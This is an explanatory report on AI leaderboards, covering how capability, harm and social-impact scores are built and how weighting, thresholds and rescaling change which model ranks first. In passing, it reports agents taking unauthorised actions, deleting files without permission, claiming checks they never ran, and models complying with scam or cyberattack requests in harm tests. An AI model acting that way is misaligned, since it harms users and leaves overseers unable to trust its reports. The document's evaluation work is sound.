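# Capability and harm scores on AI leaderboards, and whether separate social-impact leaderboards would change which models people choose

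## What do leaderboards rank, and what counts as a measure of harm?

A leaderboard is a public, updated ranking of AI models. Language models write text or computer code in reply to a request, called a prompt, and their leaderboards rank them by results on fixed tests or by user votes. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release models, use the rankings to show how a new model compares with its rivals. Practitioners, who choose models for research, products or organisations, use them to narrow a long list of candidates to a few. Many leaderboards cover only how well models perform tasks. Some also report harm scores, and their operators differ over whether to include these in the main score or report them separately.

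### From test items to a rank

A test-based leaderboard uses one or more benchmarks, each a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) divide a benchmark into a task, a protocol for running the test, the raw data, the correct answers and a metric that turns a model's answers into a number.

PubMedQA, a medical benchmark described in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), is a simple case. Models answer research questions with yes, no or maybe. One question is whether mitochondria help to remodel lace plant leaves during programmed cell death, and the right answer depends on the abstract of a particular article. Experts labelled the 500 questions in the test set, and the metric is accuracy, so a model that gets 400 of them right scores 80%.

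The leaderboard of Ruby on Rails (2026), the software project behind a framework for building websites, ranks AI models by the share of test runs they solve. In September 2026 the project tested Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, on 21 tasks, with three runs per task. The model solved 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%, and tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place among 17 models. Claude Fable 5, an older model, solved one run fewer and scored 90%. Because the two leaders had the same accuracy, the project compared their cost and speed. All 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5, and the typical run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 9.7 minutes with Opus 5. A model's score also depends on whether the leaderboard counts runs or tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so counting those tasks would have given it 95%.

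Few leaderboards are as easy to trace as this one. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,045 of them in 2024 and found five ways of producing a ranking:

| How the results reach the leaderboard | Share of 1,045 |
|---|---|
| Operators or contributors bring in results from papers, model documentation or their own tests | 61.63% |
| Operators or independent judges run the models on a benchmark and score each one | 41.15% |
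| Contributors run the test and send in the model's answers for scoring | 9.09% |
| Judges compare the answers of two models at a time | 2.58% |
| People rate the model directly, without a test run | 0.38% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 150 leaderboards used several methods. The most common method is also the cheapest for the operator, and it lets a model's rank depend on a score its own developer calculated. More than half of the leaderboards were on one site, Papers With Code, where any registered user could add, edit or remove results. Nearly a fifth had no links to a paper, code or website for the models they ranked. The researchers also confirmed 476 operating faults, including hundreds of scores of −1 on one leaderboard where that score was impossible, and a safety leaderboard from which models disappeared when a visitor applied a filter.

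### How an arena turns votes into ratings

An arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by having people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Only 27 of the 1,045 leaderboards compared models in pairs, and not all of those used human voters. The 27 include Arena, one of the most prominent rankings in the field, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, reads two answers and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more, before it joins the ranking.

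To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every model a strength, written θ, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A wins 62 of 100 votes against B, the estimated gap between their strengths is ln(62/38), or about 0.49. If a third model, C, splits 100 votes evenly with B, then C has the same strength as B, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 62% of the time, even though nobody has compared A and C. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so the software calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena normally multiplies these strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a cosmetic step that puts them in the range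 of chess ratings.

Small rating gaps therefore mean very little. In September 2026 Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. With a one-point gap, the two Claude models would split votes about evenly. With a 13-point lead, Fable 5 would win roughly 51 or 52 of every 100 votes against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each rating also has a margin of error. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source rating code, includes an example with models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with a rating of 1124 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1118 to 1131. An earlier preview of the same model has 1098 (1082 to 1114) and Grok 4 has 1093 (1078 to 1108), so these two are too close to separate. In 2024, Arena handled such cases by setting a model's rank at one plus the number of models that were statistically better. If "statistically better" means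 that the intervals do not overlap, five models in the example share second place.

Arena also corrects for voters' biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

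The result is a measure of what voters prefer, whatever their reasons. One voter may reject an abusive answer, and another may reject a polite refusal. Both votes go into the same number, and nobody can recover the harm from it afterwards. (Arena rankings have other weaknesses, which bear on how far rank should guide use.)

### Capability, harm and social impact

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the capabilities, behaviours and impacts of AI systems as concepts that need careful definition before measurement. Leaderboard scores fall into much the same three categories.

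A capability score measures how well a model does tasks such as coding, reasoning or answering questions, so a higher score is better. The lace plant question is one such task.

A harm score measures a model's tendency to produce harmful output, such as abuse, stereotypes or help with crime. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a harm ranking that Arena published on 3 December 2026. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, typically for help with a scam, a cyberattack or an invasion of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each received every request five times. They worked as agents, able to use software tools as well as write, in a test environment with no internet connection. Another model then judged whether they had really helped.

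On average the models complied with harmful requests in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Researchers call this share the attack success rate, and unlike accuracy, lower is better. As with the Rails tasks, the result depends on the scoring rule. The average rises to 28.8% if one success in five attempts is enough to count. In 29.5% of cases a model took an action before refusing, which a test of the final reply alone would miss. The attack success rate also does not measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

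A social-impact measure covers effects on people and society, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy, labour and environmental impact. To measure unequal performance, for example, an evaluator can ask a model the lace plant question and the rest of the benchmark in both English and Bengali, then compare the results. Suppose the model gets 90% right in English and 60% in Bengali. A capability leaderboard that averaged the two languages would show 75%. The social-impact measure is the 30-point gap, and a smaller gap is better.

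### How far social impact extends beyond harmful output

No list of social impacts is generally accepted, but other researchers have adopted the one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). Solaiman, Talat and colleagues developed it in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. It has seven categories for a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has put them to a particular use. The last column below shows whether an evaluator could measure each category by sending the model prompts and reading the replies.

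| Category | Example of a measure | Visible in the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | How often answers tie a group to a stereotype | Yes |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Share of answers with hateful or threatening language | Yes, though cultures differ on what is offensive |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy by language, dialect or group | Yes, if the evaluator breaks down the results |
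| Privacy and data protection | Amount of personal data a model repeats from its training text | Partly; answers do not show whether people consented |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | No |
| Financial costs | Spending on data, computing and hosting | No; usage prices are often public, but training costs often are not |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, working conditions and psychological support | No |

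Harm scores mostly measure the categories in the top two rows, and privacy when a model leaks personal details. Three of the seven categories don't concern what a model writes.

Solaiman and colleagues add five categories that apply only once people are using a system: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Help with cyberattacks, a standard item in harm tests, falls under concentration of authority in this scheme, so harmful output and wider social impact overlap. The researchers suggest measuring trust in the media with repeated surveys, since no set of prompts would reveal it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) likewise argues that to measure effects on jobs, political polarisation and local water supplies, an evaluator has to study the economy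 or the place in which people use the system.

Testing a model's answers cannot measure some of its effects, such as energy use. Two models could return the same sentence while one used ten times as much electricity as the other. The difference would come from the size of the model, the chips and the data centre, and the emissions would also depend on how the local grid produced its power. Training uses additional energy before the model has any users. To measure any of this, an evaluator needs records of hardware, running time and power draw. Even those records would not settle a model's carbon footprint, because researchers have not agreed on what to include, such as the manufacture of the chips.

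The labour behind a model is even less visible. Developers rely on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, to label training data and check what models produce. Some of them spend long periods looking at graphic violence or material showing child abuse. Developers often use this manual review to make a model's output less harmful, so a good harm score can depend in part on work that would count against the model on a labour measure. Someone reading the model's answers sees the improvement but not the work behind it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same seven categories, concludes that only developers can report with authority on moderation labour, financial costs, training infrastructure and the origin of training data. A leaderboard operator therefore depends on what developers choose to disclose about these matters.

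### Four ways a leaderboard can treat harm

A **composite score** is one number that the leaderboard's operator computes from several measures. When Arena launched a ranking of agents in June 2026, for instance, it averaged each agent's scores on five performance signals, such as whether users marked a task as a success and how well the agent took corrections. A composite that covers harm includes a harm score in the same calculation.

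In **side-by-side reporting**, one page shows capability and harm in separate columns without adding them together. *Safety on GAIA*, a Princeton University page about agents on a benchmark called GAIA, gives each agent's accuracy, reliability and safety. The top three all have a perfect safety score of 1.00, but their accuracy is 28.1%, 71.5% and 74.7%. A practitioner can use such columns to apply a threshold rule, choosing the most capable model among those that meet a minimum standard on harm. With a minimum safety score of 1.00, they would choose the third-place agent from these three.

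A **separate leaderboard** ranks models only on measures of harm or social impact. One example is HELM-Safety, from a Stanford research centre. Another is the ranking in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios for behaviour such as dishonesty and manipulation. Models can rank differently on these leaderboards than on capability leaderboards. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most capability benchmarks while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first for safety (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

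Some leaderboards have no harm figure. The Rails ranking covers accuracy, cost and speed. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from capability benchmarks into one number, such as 155.55 for Claude Opus 4.6, and has no counterpart for harm.

One operator can treat harm in several of these ways at once. Arena's price comparison for text models lists each model's rating, developer, licence and price, but has no column for harm. Since 8 October 2026 the site has also had an Alignment Index, which separately ranks agents by failures such as taking unauthorised actions or presenting unfinished work as complete. A practitioner who looks only at the text ratings will not see it.

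## Why do some leaderboards combine capability with harm, while others leave harm out?

The best-known general rankings of late 2026 mostly left harm out of a model's overall score. Arena's text ranking uses votes, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses capability benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes its Intelligence Index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as a weighted average of nine tests. None of the three operators lists a test for abuse, stereotypes or help with crime among the parts of its overall score.

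### What today's headline scores contain

| Ranking | What goes into the headline number | Closest thing to a harm measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Votes between two anonymous answers, corrected for style | No separate part; some voters may react to harm |
| Arena, Coding Index for agents | Task completion, praise against complaints, response to corrections, reliability on the command line | None of the four; Arena ranks alignment separately |
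| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, 25% each | 5% for avoiding false answers; penalties in another test worth 5% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results from 41 benchmarks, as of June 2026 | None mentioned in Epoch's criteria for choosing benchmarks |

Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of every test in its index, which makes the index the easiest to analyze. A test of general knowledge makes up 15% of the total score, and a third of that 15% depends on avoiding hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact. If two models differed only in their hallucination rates, 10% and 50%, their index scores would differ by 2 points.

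The other penalty comes from a test of office automation. Each task has objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break, such as a customer's record staying unchanged. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives scores 90% for the task, but breaking one guardrail reduces that score to zero. Good work elsewhere in the index can still make up for violations, because the test has a weight of only 5%. An agent that broke guardrails in a tenth of the tasks would lose at most half a point on the index.

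Artificial Analysis also tests models in 16 languages, and reports those results separately from its index, which is mainly in English. Whether a model works much worse in Bengali or Yoruba is a social-impact question, and a reader who wants to know has to look beyond the index score.

Arena similarly scores agents' coding and alignment in separate indexes. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models in November and listed the four signals in the table. The Alignment Index covered 27 models when it launched in October. It used 90,000 real sessions, in which failures ranged from deleting files without permission to reporting checks the agent had never made. Someone choosing a coding agent may therefore find its coding rank but no alignment figure for the same version.

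Operators could also keep harmful models off a ranking, but Arena's listing rules do not require a model to pass a harm test. They require that the public can download the model, reach it through a paid interface or use it in a public service, with an exception for some early releases.

Epoch AI has a separate cybersecurity index, which uses some benchmarks that its general index does not. The cybersecurity index measures how well a model performs cyber tasks, and a higher score is better. These skills can also help an attacker, but the index is not a harm score, because a model that refused every request from criminals could score the same as one that helped with them all.

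### HELM measured harm on the same tasks as accuracy

Stanford researchers took a different approach in November 2022 with HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios. A scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about Wikipedia articles in English. For each one, the researchers tried to measure seven properties:

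- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, for example to typing errors in the question
- fairness, for example whether accuracy falls when the question is in another dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The researchers could therefore use a single question to check whether a model answered correctly, how it handled typing errors or a different dialect, and whether its text contained toxic language. They obtained results for 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and property (87.5%). They also ran 26 more specialised scenarios on subjects such as disinformation and copyright.

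Earlier benchmarks usually measured accuracy on the main tasks and tested toxicity with a separate set of prompts. Liang and colleagues objected to this because they wanted to keep toxicity and other properties from becoming "second-class citizens to accuracy", and to measure harm in the settings where people would use the models. A model that writes nothing toxic in response to prompts designed to provoke it may still write something toxic when it summarises the news.

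Developers' reports had also made models hard to compare. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. HELM raised average coverage to 96%, so a reader could compare almost any two of the 30 models on the same tasks.

The HELM researchers measured models on all seven properties but reported each property separately instead of combining them into one score. They explained that the importance of each property depends on a person's values and on how the model is used, which also counts against any fixed formula. Efficiency may matter more in a mobile app, for example. With separate results, readers could see the trade-offs and decide how much each property mattered.

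This approach took a lot of money and computing time. According to *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), the launch statement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the team sent about 17 million requests to the models. Using the commercial models cost $38,000, and running the open ones took almost 20,000 hours on graphics chips.

### HELM Lite kept only capability

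In December 2023, about a year after HELM's launch, the same research centre released a smaller benchmark. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, called the original comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite covers only capabilities, including new tests in medicine, law and translation. The announcement explains most of the cuts:

| What the researchers dropped | Their stated reason |
|---|---|
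| Robustness and fairness | The simple measures in HELM correlated well with accuracy |
| Calibration | Many newer models did not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it |
| Information retrieval | It was very expensive to run |
| Bias and toxicity | No specific reason; a new benchmark would cover safety |

They planned the safety benchmark with a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. HELM-Safety, the separate ranking, came later.

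The reason for dropping fairness is only partly convincing. Fairness tests add little to a ranking if they put models in nearly the same order as accuracy tests do. But Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that some models had large drops in fairness and robustness on some scenarios, despite the overall correlation, and it presented catching these exceptions as an advantage of measuring several properties. A hospital choosing a model for patients who speak a particular dialect would care more about one such drop than about the average across all models.

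Moving safety to another benchmark also brought back the arrangement that the HELM paper had criticised. A reader of HELM Lite could see which of the year's new models was best at medical questions without seeing anything about toxicity. The researchers disclosed this gap, putting safety first in their list of subjects that HELM Lite did not cover.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged in one truthfulness test

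Part of HELM Lite's appeal was its simplicity, which Liang and colleagues said was inspired by the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had opened that leaderboard in 2023 for models that anyone could download. By the end of the year, it ranked them by a plain average of their scores on six tests. Five covered capabilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The sixth, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, using questions such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot.

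TruthfulQA made up a sixth of this composite score, so a 12-point gain on it raised a model's total by 2 points, as much as a 12-point gain in mathematics would have. Yet it was a weak measure of harm, because it did not test for abuse or for help with crime. It is also unclear how much it added to the other five tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, largely track capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as progress on safety. If more capable models tend to score better on TruthfulQA anyway, including it partly rewards the same ability twice.

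In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones, because the leading models were scoring close to humans on several of the originals. The new tests covered following instructions, advanced mathematics, graduate-level science, long reasoning problems and broad knowledge, but none measured truthfulness or harm. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025.

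### Reasons for combining

Arena has explained most clearly why an operator would combine two kinds of quality in one score. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena argued that voters rarely have time to check facts, so they may miss errors, while accuracy alone does not show whether an answer addresses the question. Arena says the ranking is meant to capture "the harm of confident misstatements", but it does not cover other kinds of harm.

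To build it, Arena takes a sample of contests and extracts factual claims from both answers. Software agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the contest on factuality, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. Arena then estimates the model strengths that best fit both the votes and the factuality results. By default, votes count for 75% and factuality for 25%.

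With only two models, the calculation is a weighted average. Suppose model A wins 52% of the votes against model B but has an average result of 40% on factuality. A's combined figure is 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 40%, or 49%, so B leads. If A wins 62% of the votes with the same factuality result, its combined figure is 56.5% and it stays ahead. Arena says that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That is likely when vote shares are close, as they often are among the leaders, but a model with a large lead in votes could stay first despite a fairly poor record on facts.

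Arena found only a weak positive correlation between votes and factuality. When it gave factuality more weight, models from OpenAI rose or held steady, while those from Anthropic and Google fell or held steady. One model each from Meta and Baidu dropped heavily. However, the default view still shows votes without the factuality results, and visitors have to switch on the combined ranking.

Operators also cite convenience as a reason to combine scores, though they are referring to capability scores. Artificial Analysis calls its index a helpful synthesis for comparing models. Epoch AI wants a single scale that remains useful after models have mastered the older benchmarks. The same argument could apply to harm, since one number is easier to read and repeat than a table of seven. In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento wants developers to feature an easily understood alignment number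 when they announce a model. This would make harm more visible without adding it to the capability score.

Two further arguments for a composite can be inferred from how rankings work, though none of these operators makes them in full. One is that readers cannot skip harm if it is already in the score. HELM addresses a similar concern about neglect by measuring everything on the same tasks instead. The other is that developers who want a high rank would have to reduce harm as well as improve capability.

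The strength of that incentive depends on the weights. In the Artificial Analysis index, a developer who cut a model's hallucination rate from 50% to 10% would gain 2 points. Raising the model's average coding result by 8 points would have the same effect, because coding makes up a quarter of the index. A developer interested only in rank would choose whichever was easier. A composite score therefore gives developers a reason to reduce harm only if the harm component has a large enough weight, or if other improvements have become harder to make.

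### Reasons for leaving harm out

One reason operators give is cost, which shaped HELM Lite as a whole, although the researchers did not give it as their specific reason for cutting bias and toxicity. Cost is a less convincing explanation for Artificial Analysis, which already pays for demanding tests, including one in which agents can take up to 500 turns on each of 91 business tasks. The company could probably afford to test harmful requests too, so leaving them out looks more like a choice about what the index is for.

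Epoch AI is explicit about that choice. It compares its index to an IQ test and wants to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that models have not all reached the top of the scale. The mathematics also reflects this purpose. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then predicts the model's score:

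expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model rated 140 should score about 25% and one rated 150 should score 72%. WeirdML is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the same models should score 39% and 59%.

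In this formula the slope is always positive, so a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. That fits capability tests well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for having a single index.

A harm test might not fit the formula. If more capable models complied with more harmful requests, because they understood them better and could carry them out, then scores would fall as capability rose on a scale where higher meant less harm. The formula could not represent that pattern. At best it would give the test a nearly flat slope, so the result would hardly affect the index. If harm scores did improve with capability, they would fit easily but add little information beyond the capability score. Epoch AI does not make this argument, but it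 follows from the formula.

An ordinary average does not have this problem, but it requires scores in a common unit. HELM Lite's tests use different accuracy measures, and Liang and colleagues called averaging them "dubious semantically". They instead ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. If a model beats 18 of 20 other models on medical questions and 10 of 20 on translation, its win rates are 90% and 50%, and its mean win rate is 70%.

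The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the ranking. If the operator adds ten weak models and our model beats them all, its mean rises to 80% even though its answers have not changed. An operator who combined accuracy with toxicity would face the same choice between mismatched units and a score that changes with the other models ranked.

Disagreement over definitions may also lead some leaderboards to omit harm, though these operators do not give that reason. The HELM paper describes concepts such as fairness as contested and measurable in many ways. *Pressure Reveals Character* notes that both human and AI judgements of a model's behaviour may be unreliable or biased. A ranking of harm also requires someone to decide which requests a model should refuse, while a mathematics test usually has agreed answers. Still, the need for judgement does not rule a test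 out, since Artificial Analysis already uses AI judges to assess how professional a document looks.

Saturation would rule out some harm tests, much as it led Hugging Face to replace its original six tests. If every leading model refused nearly all the requests in an old harm test, the results would not separate them. Other harm tests still separate models, such as Arena's December 2026 harm ranking, where compliance rates differed widely.

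Operators may also think that readers mainly want to know which model does the best work, though this is a guess about their motives. Arena says it earns money from evaluations for businesses, AI labs and developers, and these customers could want harm results as well as capability results. Another practical obstacle may be that each developer uses a different harm test, which would prevent operators from simply copying the scores into a table. Before the Alignment Index existed, fargento found that alignment results were hard to compare across companies and could not find a standard number for models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though this was one person's search.

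### Refusals in arena votes

An arena combines capability and harm because each vote judges a whole answer. The weight each gets isn't chosen by anyone, but depends on what the voters ask for and what they like.

Arena provides little evidence on how voters treat refusals. In its discussion of factuality, it notes that a model can be perfectly factual by refusing to give an informative answer, and that such answers do poorly with voters. It gives no win rate for them and doesn't distinguish a refusal to help with a scam from a refusal to answer a harmless medical question. The remark supports the view that refusing usually loses votes, but it doesn't show whether voters make an exception when the request is harmful.

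Votes in the text arena may not often penalize harmful answers, because the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote. Someone who actually wants help with a scam is likely to prefer the answer that provides it, and the intended victim has no vote. Other visitors write harmful prompts to test the models, and some of these visitors may vote for a refusal.

Suppose two models are equally good at ordinary tasks and are compared in 1,000 contests, 20 of which begin with a harmful request. One model refuses all 20 and the other complies. If they split the remaining 980 votes evenly and voters always prefer compliance, the model that refuses wins 490 votes, or 49%. If voters always prefer refusal, it wins 51%. A model that handles harmful requests the same way as its rival but mistakenly refuses 20 harmless ones would also finish with 49% if it lost all of those contests. The rating would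 then be the same for refusing harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. Among the leading models, a difference this small can be enough to change the order.

Arena removes some kinds of votes before calculating ratings. In 2025 it reported that its filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that less than 4% came from conversations in which the user tried to identify the model. It also excludes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, mentions no filter or correction for refusals.

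When one model makes factual claims and the other makes none, Arena records a tie on factuality if the claims are true and a loss for the model that made them if they are false. A refusal with no factual claims therefore cannot lose on this measure, and Arena relies on votes to penalize models that refuse too much. Those votes may also count against a justified refusal.

Agent rankings may have a similar effect, because several of their signals come from users. According to Arena's description at launch, its agent ranking counted a task as a success if the user approved it or if praise outnumbered complaints. A user whose harmful request had failed would have little reason to give approval or praise. Fixed tests can also penalise caution. Artificial Analysis notes that a model may lose points when every available service offering it blocks a question, although the company considers the effect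 too small to matter.

Arena could try to isolate the effect of refusals on votes, as it already does for style. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a ranking that controlled for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. The method adds terms for these features to the formula that estimates models' strengths from votes. If greater length added 0.2 to a model's advantage, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 55% of the time. The formula would attribute the extra wins to length and leave the two models' strengths equal.

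A similar term for refusals would show how many votes models lose on average by refusing. But it would remove the penalty for refusing a harmless question along with the penalty for refusing a dangerous one, so the rating would still not measure harm. To separate the two, Arena would first have to label which requests a model should refuse, the same judgement a harm test requires.

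## What happens to a ranking when harm is averaged in?

An operator who includes harm in a model's overall score has to choose a formula, and the formula can determine which model ranks first. The example here uses four invented models, each with a capability score and a harm-test score out of 100. Higher is better on both, and a harm-test score of 95 means the model behaved acceptably in 95% of the test cases.

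| Model | Capability | Harm test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 84 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 95 |
| D | 70 | 97 |

### Weighted averages

The simplest composite is a weighted mean. If c is the capability score, h the harm-test score and w the weight on capability, between 0 and 1, then

composite = w × c + (1 − w) × h

With more tests, the operator multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. These are the composites for the four models:

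| Weight on capability | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 83.5 | C |
| 75% | 82.5 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 76.8 | B |
| 80% | 84.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 | A |
| 90% | 87.0 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 72.7 | A |

A and B tie at w = 20/26, or about 77%, where A's 6-point lead on capability offsets B's 20-point lead on the harm test. B and C tie at about 71%, so B ranks first only in the narrow range between those two weights. An operator could defend 70%, 75% or 80% about equally well, and each would put a different model first.

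*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on composite indicators, argues that weights in a sum like this one measure substitutability, meaning how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. On this reading, a 20% weight on harm does not mean that harm is a fifth of what matters. With the other 80% on capability, one capability point makes up for four harm-test points. A's 6-point capability lead therefore makes up for 24 harm-test points, which is more than the 20 it lacks.

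Operators can also set this exchange rate without intending to. If a leaderboard has nine capability tests and one harm test and takes a plain average, harm gets 10% of the weight. Should our four models score about the same on all nine capability tests, A wins. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), from the research centre behind HELM, is a real case. It compares models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks, one of which, AraTrust, is a safety test with direct attacks, indirect attacks and harmless requests that contain sensitive words. Safety therefore has a seventh of the weight, or about 14%. The weight made no difference to first place, because one model, Arabic.AI's LLM-X, had the highest score on AraTrust and on five of the other six benchmarks. (Arabic.AI also collaborated on the leaderboard.)

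Even the weights within a single test can change a ranking. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, tested ten older language models on film reviews and gave harder reviews more weight. Depending on how they defined difficulty, six to nine of the models changed rank.

### Threshold rules and models that no other model beats

A threshold rule doesn't require deciding how many capability points one harm-test point is worth. A minimum harm-test score of 75 rules out A, so the choice is B, the most capable model left. Raising the minimum to 90 also rules out B, and the choice becomes C.

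*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) describes the same approach for search systems, with limits on response time or cost. It also lists two variants. The first sets a minimum capability and picks the remaining model with the best harm score. With a minimum of 75, that model is C. The second applies a filter and then ranks the remaining models by a weighted score. If our practitioner drops models that score below 75 on the harm test and then puts 80% of the weight on capability, B wins, whereas the same weights without the filter gave A.

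One drawback of a threshold is that moving it by a single point can remove a model from the list. B, which scores 80 on the harm test, passes a minimum of 80 but fails a minimum of 81. If the test had 500 requests, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so chance could decide whether B is listed. A threshold also gives no credit for scoring above the minimum. With a minimum of 75, C's 15-point lead over B on the harm test does not affect their ranking.

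None of our four models beats another on both capability and harm, so switching from one to another means giving up some capability or accepting more harm. Economists call such options non-dominated. On a chart of capability against harm, such as Microsoft's trade-off chart, they form the outer edge. Liang and colleagues expected few models to be dominated in a broad evaluation like HELM, because with enough tests, each model in almost any pair will beat the other on at least one.

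A non-dominated model can fail to rank first under a weighted mean, whatever the weights. Suppose B scored 77 on the harm test instead of 80. No other model would beat it on both measures, and it would still be chosen under a minimum harm-test score of 75. But the point halfway between A and C has a capability of 84 and a harm-test score of 77.5, slightly better than B. Its composite score is the average of A's and C's, so A or C finishes ahead of B whenever the harm test has any weight. If capability has all the weight, A wins. A practitioner who wanted a compromise would therefore never find B at the top of the list.

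### An irrelevant model can change the winner

Our two scores are both out of 100, but real measures often have different units, such as accuracy and carbon emissions. Operators can put them on a common scale by min-max rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores come from the models in the ranking. Capability runs from 70 to 90 in our example, so B's 84 becomes 14/20, or 0.70. The harm test runs from 60 to 97, so B's 80 becomes 20/37, or 0.54. With equal weights, B averages 0.62, and C ranks first with 0.67.

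A fifth model, E, has a capability score of 70 and a harm-test score of 0. Nobody would choose it, since D is just as capable and does far better on the harm test. But adding it lowers the minimum harm-test score from 60 to 0, which pushes the other four models close together at the top of that scale.

| Model | Composite before E | Composite after E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.76 |
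| C | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | – | 0.00 |

A now wins, and the order of A, B and C has reversed, though none of their answers changed. Adding E, a terrible model, cut the value of a harm-test point for the others from 20/37 of a capability point (0.54) to 20/97 (0.21).

Mean win rate, the HELM Lite method, avoids units altogether. For n tests and m models,

mean win rate of x = (1/n) × Σ (number of models that x beats on a test) / (m − 1)

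where the sum runs over the tests. In our example this gives a four-way tie at 50%, because the harm test puts the models in exactly the opposite order to capability. Suppose A's developer also enters F, a weaker version of A that scores 86 on capability and 50 on the harm test. A beats F on both measures and rises to 62.5%, while B, C and D stay at 50%. D's developer could do the same by entering a weaker version of D. Under this rule a company can gain rank by releasing a second, worse model.

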